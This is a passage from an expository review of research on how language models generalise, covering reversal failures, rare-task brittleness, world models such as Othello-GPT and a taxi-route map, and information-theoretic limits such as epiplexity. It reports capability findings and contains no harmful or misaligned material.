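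Recent large models do much better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Among the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed that order. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

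In multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model given "Oasis" as an option could instead check it in the direction it has learned, from the band to the club. Reasoning might help in the same way, by producing candidates to check. Well-known facts also appear on the web in both orders, so these results don't show what a model infers from one order alone.

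The original failure persists in controlled experiments. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on new facts by ordinary next-token prediction and again found almost no correct reversals. When they hid parts of each sentence and had the model restore them, performance improved, reaching 45% on invented celebrities. It fell back to zero if the model never had to restore the name that came first. The internal representations looked as though the model had stored each fact twice, once for each direction, rather than once in a form that works both ways.

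However, next-token prediction may not make this failure unavoidable. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about whom Alice married, but a model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none before. For a simplified one-layer transformer, Ma and colleagues prove that training in one direction gives all the candidate names the same score on the reverse question, and that the extra sentences make the right name score highest. As in the addition network, several solutions fit the data, and a small change in training affects which one the network learns.

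### Rare tasks and irrelevant details

A model that has learned a general procedure should apply it equally well to common and uncommon cases. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would not, because their training rewards predicting probable text. The researchers tested this on tasks with exactly one right answer.

In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12, though both are equally hard. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the calculation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got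 the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher was 51% when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. At reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

These results count strongly against the idea that GPT-4 was following an exact procedure. They don't rule out a rougher one, since guessing alone would not decode 13% of improbable sentences. GPT-4 seems to have combined a rough calculation with its expectations about what people write, as people do when they read bad handwriting. This works well for ordinary text but poorly for unusual text, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to find new things.

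Newer models have reduced the problem. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason step by step, did much better on many of the same tests but still did worse when tasks or answers were improbable. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions that spell out a strategy for a task. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. It also helped some weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. So part of the difficulty was finding the right procedure, which a model could often follow once it was written out.

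In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and in one version added a remark that made no difference to the answer. A problem about picking kiwis, for example, mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%, though the drop was much smaller for OpenAI's o1-preview.

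A model that had understood the problem would have ignored the size of the kiwis. But school problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so it is reasonable for a model trained on them to treat every number as relevant. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with ciphers, because in both cases an expectation that is usually right overrode the details of the problem. The kiwi mistake is evidence of brittle reasoning in the models of 2024, not of memorised answers.

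### Extrapolation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that such failures have a common cause. He holds that neural networks generalise well to cases between their training examples and badly to cases outside them. In one experiment, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. When the network was given 1111, it produced 1110. People who see a few such examples usually assume that the rule is to copy the whole number. But the network had separate weights for each digit, and those for the last digit had only been trained to output 0.

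The addition network does not contradict this, because every number from 0 to 112 appeared in dozens of its training sums. The unseen sums only paired those numbers in new ways. The experiment with hidden cities even supports Marcus to some extent. The models predicted distances over 2,000 km with an average error of 283 km, but they did worse on shorter distances, which had never occurred in their training. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing numbers outside the range seen in training.

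However, what counts as "outside" depends on how a network represents its input. Marcus's network could not transfer what it had learned about one digit to another because it used separate weights for each. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which makes such transfer easier but doesn't guarantee it. Qwen's exact translations into symbols that were not in the prompt are hard to describe as filling a gap between known examples.

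Defenders can add that a model trained on trillions of words will rarely meet a question that lies outside everything it has seen. Marcus can reply that this only hides the weakness, which will show when someone asks about something really new. The reversal experiments partly support him, because models fail to reverse new facts they have seen in only one order, though they do well on famous ones. But Ma and colleagues changed how a model generalises with a few sentences that contained no new information, so at least this failure is not a fixed limit of neural networks.

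## World models inside language models

A network can handle cases outside its training data by learning how the things in the data work. A street map, for example, also covers trips that nobody has written about, and a law of physics covers planets that nobody has described. Bender and colleagues denied in 2021 that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers have since found something like a world model in many networks, but other networks predict almost perfectly and still seem to lack the world model that researchers looked for. Researchers also often mean different things by "world model".

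### Three senses of "world model"

The model that learned from passengers' notes about buses could have a map of the city in three senses:

- The map is **readable** if a probe can extract the state of the domain from the model's representations, such as the stop that a described trip has reached.
- The map is **used** if the model's output depends on it. When a researcher edits the representation so that it stands for another stop, the model should give directions that are right from there.
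- The map is **assumed** if the model relies on it when it learns something new. Suppose someone teaches the model which stops have ticket machines, using descriptions of trips that end at a stop with or without one. A model that assumes the map will then give the same answer for all trips that end at the same stop, even if the examples covered only one of them.

On Salvaggio's reading, only a map that the model uses would refute the 2021 denial that language models have "any" model of the world, at least for the domain the map covers. Because the denial covers "any" model, the map could be incomplete and partly wrong, and the language model would not have to apply it to new tasks. Whether it can do so still matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that a language model will handle unfamiliar problems.

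### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have changed colour several times.

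Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on the move lists of 20 million games, in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, and the training data didn't include the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

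Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's representations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up the network's internal numbers with fixed weights, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A slightly more powerful probe was wrong on only 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when trained on an untrained network, so the low error rate was not just a result of the probe computing the board on its own.

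To see whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted its internal numbers until the probe's reading showed one disc in the opposite colour, and let the network finish its calculation. They counted an error for each legal move on the edited board that was missing from the network's top choices, and for each illegal move among them. The network's choices averaged 2.68 errors per board before the edit and 0.12 after it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised what to do on those boards, because no game in its training data led to them.

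The linear probes' poor result depended on how the researchers had labelled the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were right on up to 99.6% of squares. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse itself after every move, because black is the player's own colour on one move and the opponent's on the next. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the representation in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

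In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99%, and that the board features were very similar across models.

Othello-GPT has a world model that researchers can read from its activations and that the network uses to predict moves. This refutes the general claim that a network trained only to continue sequences can't model what the sequences describe. A critic can answer that lists of random moves are not language, and that Othello is a tiny world whose rules have no exceptions.

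### Many local rules

The network could still be calculating its internal board in a rather clumsy way. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often had the right set of legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so simpler cues may be enough to find them. But the network still used the board, because editing it in late positions changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

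In 2024 other researchers tried to reverse-engineer how the network works out the board, and found many small rules that each apply to a few squares. One neuron, a single unit of the network, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The network does not apply this rule to other parts of the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. The researchers also examined the 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. For about three quarters of them, they found neurons in three of the eight layers that detect the arrangement almost perfectly. These neurons usually also detect other arrangements that allow the same move.

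A person needs only one rule about trapping discs and can apply it anywhere. A network with hundreds of special cases may lack one for a rare position, which could explain its occasional illegal moves. However, a transformer with eight layers can't update the board one move at a time through a game of 60 moves, so it has to make many checks at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks when it runs, even if its code is only a few lines long. The local rules therefore don't show that the network lacks a model of the board, though they are a reason to doubt that it could apply what it knows about the board to a different task.

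### Maps of places and dates

Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more relevant to the dispute. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models names of places and events, recorded the internal activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The probes worked, so a weighted sum of a model's activations is enough to place a city on a map or an event on a timeline.

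Probes can recover these maps, but probing doesn't show whether the models use them or how training on text produced them. One explanation of how the maps formed makes them look much less impressive.

### Why the months form a circle

When researchers plot a language model's representations of the twelve months, the points form a circle in calendar order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the same circle in much simpler word-embedding models, such as word2vec. These models give each word a vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

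Their proof starts from a table M of how strongly each pair of words is associated. If P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> are the probabilities of each word, then

$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

This is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in this table, called its leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues observe that how often two months occur together in text depends almost entirely on the time between them. For example, January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. Each row of the months' table is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are waves.

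A made-up table for the four seasons shows how waves lead to a circle. Suppose that each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The table has one pattern that is the same for all seasons, (1, 1, 1, 1), and two that rise and fall once a year, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). A model that uses the two yearly patterns as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle in the order of the seasons, although the table contains only associations between words.

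The twelve months also produce faster, weaker waves, which add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. The slowest wave changes steadily from one end of the curve to the other, so a linear probe can extract a date from it, and adding faster waves makes the date more precise. The same reasoning works in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns that would result if the association between two US states depended only on the distance between them, and found similar patterns in word embeddings and in a large language model.

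They then removed all co-occurrences of two months from the English Wikipedia data, which is like deleting every sentence that mentions both. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May", which has other meanings). This is possible because each month's associations with other seasonal words depend on its place in the year. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not restore it. The yearly waves grow stronger with the number of seasonal words, so removing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects them.

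Both sides can cite this result. A critic can say that the maps only reflect surface statistics, since counting pairs of words is enough to produce them and few people think word2vec has a model of the world. This is a good argument against treating a successful probe as evidence of anything deeper.

A defender can answer that the counts have this pattern because the world has seasons. People ski in winter and write about it, and the model recovers the time of year from thousands of faint traces like this, even when no sentence compares two months. Karkada and colleagues themselves say that models trained only on text evidently develop a form of "perceptual grounding", such as representing hues as a colour wheel.

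A map derived from word counts can still be a map, just as a surveyor's map is derived from a list of measurements. The result undermines the contrast between surface statistics and world models, because a language model can get a world model from surface statistics. Whether it uses that map is a separate question, and there is some evidence that it does in the case of calendar months. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use such circular patterns to work out, for example, which month is five months after November, much as the network trained on addition modulo 113 used them to add.

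### A street map with impossible streets

Othello-GPT almost never made an illegal move, but a network can make legal moves without representing the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. But every column is a legal choice until one fills up, so if each column has room for 1,000 discs, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

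They therefore propose two tests that check more than the next move. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, there should be some continuation that the model accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. Two street corners may allow the same next turn but different turns three steps later, and a test of single turns would miss the difference.

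Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and probes seemed able to extract the taxi's location. But the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes a model produced, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Performance also collapsed when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

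In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) came to a different conclusion after looking inside one of these models, which had learned from random walks through the city. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's representations with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. When they edited the represented position to one next to the destination, the model made the right final move in at least one test for nearly every intersection. They also found a representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

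The map is less complete for streets than for intersections. When the researchers inserted the representation of an intersection and gave the model a direction to turn, the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. The paper calls the map "highly faithful", which is a little generous, but the map is clearly not a jumble of impossible streets.

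Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to how the model tracks its position. Its representations of thousands of intersections share a small space and overlap. The training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the rides in the reconstruction test started a median of 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far off, the signal for the current intersection weakened and the signal for another could take over. The model then made a turn that was legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Removing the interfering signals reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of error.

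They also repeated one of the 2024 tests, using pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The model failed on 94 of 146 pairs, although it represented the correct intersection for both routes in every pair. The test had detected unreliable navigation, which Vafa and colleagues had taken as evidence of an incoherent map. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model is fragile and that probes can give a false sense of security. But this model has a map and uses it, which contradicts, within its small domain, the 2021 claim that language models have no model of the world. The models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes could work differently internally.

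The training task also affects the map a network learns. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a network sees only two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. When trained to predict one step ahead, the network learns the steps it has seen. Because C and D both lead to E, training it to predict two steps ahead as well also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs in the training routes. On larger street networks, training models to predict further ahead helped them represent different routes with the same future similarly, but it also encouraged illegal shortcuts.

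### Predicting planets without gravity

A map that a model uses for one task may not help it with another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether models assume a world model when they learn a new task. They call their method an inductive bias probe, but it trains the model on new tasks rather than extracting information from its representations.

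Suppose that a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, starting from the first. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it at position 2. The researchers first train a model to predict such moves. Next they give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on 100 labelled sequences. Then they look at its predictions for other sequences, and repeat all this with new random labels. A model that assumes the five positions should treat all sequences that end at the same position alike. There are two measures:

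$$\text{R-IB}=P(\text{same prediction}\mid\text{same state})$$

$$\text{D-IB}=P(\text{different prediction}\mid\text{different states})$$

Both measures are necessary, because a model that always predicts 1 would score perfectly on the first. Different states often get the same label by chance, so the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table shows the results for transformers with and without the initial training on moves.

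| Domain | Trained on moves first | Same state, same prediction | Different state, different prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions | No | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five positions | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | No | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On Othello, a transformer that had learned to make legal moves did no better than one that had never seen the game, and on the second measure it did worse. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also has similar internal representations for intersections with the same legal turns. A network doesn't need to distinguish such states to predict the next move.

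The Othello result is weaker evidence against a world model than it looks, though. The test sequences all came from 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders. In the same study, prior training on moves helped a lot with some questions about the board. For example, it raised a transformer's accuracy at telling whether there were more black or white discs from 75% to 96%. A model that had learned nothing reusable about the board would not have improved so much.

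In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for simple formulas to find the law its predictions followed.

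A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model could not have inferred it from the orbits. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test system in the additional training, which left only the effect of distance to work out. The model still failed. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including these:

| Source | Force is proportional to |
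|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Three of the five laws did not include the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases.

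### Kepler or Newton

Seven months later, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to how the experiment presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a token. Each token started training with a random vector, so the network had no indication that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

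Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had only partly learned the order of the bins. The best linear probe for a bin's position had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in the model's representation. The force depends on the distance between objects, which a network can't calculate without representing their positions precisely.

In smaller experiments, they measured how the quality of such a map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

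$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions less precise. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when the network continues from its own predictions, so that the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which teaches the network to recover from small errors. Ordinary numbers then worked better than bins.

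The network still did not calculate forces precisely. It could look back over 100 earlier positions, and with so many points it is easier to fit an ellipse and continue along it than to calculate the force. Probes of the network's representations recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. Fitting an ellipse is close to Johannes Kepler's description of the planets, which gives the shape of their orbits without explaining it.

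When Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, the result was reversed. Probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse less well. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

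The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network only has to add the acceleration **a**, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This reply explains a lot, but it doesn't fully answer the 2025 study. Liu and colleagues used one planet, a sun of fixed strength and a single time step. They also relied on linear probes, which show that a force can be read from the network's internal state, while Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the model assumes Newton's laws in a new task. Liu's team chose to show the network two positions because they already knew that two are enough for Newton's laws. Someone trying to discover an unknown law would not know what to restrict or what to probe for.

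The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that calculated forces, since an ellipse based on many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy would therefore have favored the network without Newton's laws. But the ellipses correctly described the planets' orbits in this simulation, so a network can lack a Newtonian model and still have a world model.

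Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has a particular world model, and inaccurate output doesn't rule one out, as the taxi model shows. Equally accurate networks can also work differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers and recurrent networks (an older design that reads one token at a time) that predicted a walker's steps on a grid equally well. The transformers first worked out the walker's position and the elapsed time, which is more than they needed to predict the next step. The recurrent networks had no such separate stage.

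### From small models to large ones

Small models can test general claims about whether learning to predict sequences produces a world model. One network that uses an internal representation of a game board is enough to show that it can, and one accurate predictor that hasn't learned the expected laws shows that it doesn't always. But we can't infer from small models how often large language models have world models, or what those world models represent.

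Large models may well do better. Othello-GPT was trained only on moves, whereas web text includes rule books, board diagrams and arguments about strategy. The orbit model had to infer gravity from coordinates, but every large language model is trained on text that states Newton's law many times. Large models can also learn the layout of an invented grid from a prompt alone, according to work that Karkada and colleagues cite.

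But a model that has read a law may still fail to use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the remaining times. They told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though a formula that falls with the square of the distance would have fitted. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models may have failed to recognise what the numbers were rather than failed to apply the law. Still, scientists face the same situation when they have unexplained data.

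Large models may also do worse than small ones. The Othello and taxi data followed their rules without exception, while large language models learn from text in which people contradict each other and make things up. These models also split text into tokens that start with unrelated vectors, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the problem they found with bins may affect large language models too.

The direct evidence from large language models is strongest for readable maps, such as those of places and dates. There is less evidence that models use these maps, and it concerns narrow skills, such as adding months or deciding where to break a line of text. Together, these findings make it too strong to deny that language models have "any model of the world." A critic can still defend the narrower claim that language models have no single, coherent model of the world that they apply to every new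 problem. None of these experiments contradicts that claim, and the results on learning new tasks give it some support.

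## Whether a fixed body of text limits what can be learned

One argument that language models cannot learn anything new does not depend on experiments with particular models. Pretraining only processes a fixed body of text, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. If this argument is correct, a larger network or better training could never help a model learn something new.

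### What the theorem rules out

Let W be a fact about the world, X the training text and Y the trained model. The mutual information I(W;X) measures, in bits, how much the text reduces uncertainty about W. If the world affects the model only through the text, the three form a chain W → X → Y, and

$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;X)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a witness writes down the result, but gets it wrong 10% of the time. The note carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. Someone who has only the note can't learn more than that about the toss, and can learn nothing about it if the witness leaves the note blank.

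A fixed body of text does limit what a model can learn. A model cannot work out the contents of a letter that someone burned unread, or the temperature in a room where nobody took a reading, if nothing in its training text depends on them. Only a new observation would help. But a historian with the same documents has the same limit, and historians still discover things in archives.

They can do so because I(W;X) includes everything the text implies, even if no reader has noticed it. None of the training texts about City 50337 named Paris, but together they were enough to identify the city as Paris.

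The theorem also does not account for the computation needed to extract information. Suppose a text contains the number 8,051, the product of two primes. The number determines both primes, so in information theory anyone who has it already has all the information about them. Finding the primes, 83 and 97, still takes a few minutes by hand, and doing the same for a 600-digit number would take an ordinary computer far longer than anyone could wait.

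Mathematics is the extreme case because a theorem follows from its axioms, so its probability given them is 1 and its information content is −log 1 = 0. By this measure, mathematicians learn nothing from proofs. They do learn from proofs, so an argument based on this measure cannot show that language models are unable to discover theorems.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. They start from three statements that classical information theory supports but that seem to conflict with practice:

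- Deterministic processing cannot create information. Yet programs have learned strong chess strategies from nothing but the rules.
- The total information in a dataset does not depend on the order in which one reads it. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than backwards.
- A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them. Yet prediction sometimes requires methods that the process never used.

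To define their measure, imagine sending someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender may first transmit a program that predicts the data, and then whatever bits the receiver needs to correct its predictions. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. The best program is

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and the bits for the corrections are the "time-bounded entropy". A grammatical rule that takes 1,000 bits to state belongs in the program if it saves more than 1,000 bits of corrections. For a million coin tosses no rule saves anything, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. For "010101…" both are tiny. A large body of text has many regularities that are worth stating, so its epiplexity is higher.

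In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, which records a model's prediction error during training. They add up how far the loss at each step exceeds the final loss. If the losses on five successive tokens were 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, the estimate would be 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 bits. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. They acknowledge that this shortcut is not rigorous. A stricter method typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods rank datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

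They tested the measure on rows of 64 black or white cells that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, they soon predicted it almost perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish its output from random data. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training. Each rule can be written in only eight bits, but running rule 54 produced data from which a model could learn a great deal.

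AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a larger example. The rules and the learning method fit into a short program, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the finished network and would learn almost nothing from seeing it. Anyone else would learn a lot, because reproducing the network takes thousands of hours on specialised processors. However, AlphaZero is not a language model, and the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas answering questions about the world usually requires observation.

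### Learning what the source did not contain

The order of the data also matters to an observer with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, since the model had to work out how the players could have reached it. But models trained this way learned more structure and were later better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

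Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a murder mystery that reveals the murderer near the end. The author may have chosen the murderer first, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues trained models on the output of a simple program. The program made up a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, printed part of the table, and then printed a sequence generated from the full table. To predict the sequence well, a model had to use the printed probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the symbols it had seen so far. The trained models did both, although the program itself never estimated anything. This is good evidence that a model can do more than reproduce the process that generated its data.

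The Game of Life shows why such additional methods are useful. It is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Some patterns, called gliders, move one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider in open space can tell that it will have moved 100 cells after 400 steps, without calculating those steps. Someone with unlimited computing power could just run the rule, but everyone else benefits from learning about gliders and their collisions, which are not part of the rule.

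Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence. Their experiment again used rule 54. Models that predicted the final row directly picked up more structure as their compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had found the short rule itself.

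Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract, but not whether that structure is true, useful or new to people. A long, consistent fantasy saga could have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular task. It also does not recover lost information, such as the contents of the burnt letter.

### Fixed weights and new prompts

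When applied to the training text alone, the data processing inequality limits only what the trained weights contain. If a user adds new information C in the prompt, the limit on the answer becomes I(W;Y,C), the information in the weights and the prompt together. For example, a model trained before Mill station closed can still plan a route around it if a user mentions the closure.

This answers most of the "frozen" version of the critique in Manheim's list, which holds that a model with fixed weights cannot really update its beliefs. The weights determine how the model responds to an input, and the same weights can produce different responses to different evidence. The objection holds only for lasting memory, since the evidence does not change the weights.

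A more careful critic could say that fixed weights only let a model choose among patterns it already knows, so it could not use a new structure in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented maps. Each map placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid or a line, and the prompt showed which words were neighbours, using a long random walk for grids. The models then saw examples of a rule such as "move two steps down", given only as pairs of words, and had to apply it to another word.

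In the four open models tested, the representations of the words came to reflect the map's layout. But these models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time on the smaller grid, and they also did poorly on most other maps. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates instead, some models got more than 75% right. The map could therefore be read from the models' representations, but the models mostly did not use it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success with lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when they had the coordinates.

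Seven months later, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Before the real task, they showed the model up to 32 solved tasks from other invented worlds, with the words in different places. Accuracy rose for nine models from seven families, even when the other worlds had differently shaped maps.

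Probes recovered the new map equally well with and without these demonstrations. But with them, the map lay in a different part of the models' representations, and erasing it harmed the answers more. The models could apparently use a new map once they were given examples of how to use it. Needing demonstrations is still a serious weakness, because someone exploring an unfamiliar subject may have no solved examples to give the model.

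### Reasoning text, tools and experiments

A model's own reasoning adds computation but no information about the world, since the model produces it from what it already has. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can only do a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result to compute later tokens, as people do when they multiply long numbers on paper. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers can solve a larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps. The paper also argues that models "gain information from their own utterances", which is right if information means what a reasoner with limited computation can use, but wrong in Shannon's sense.

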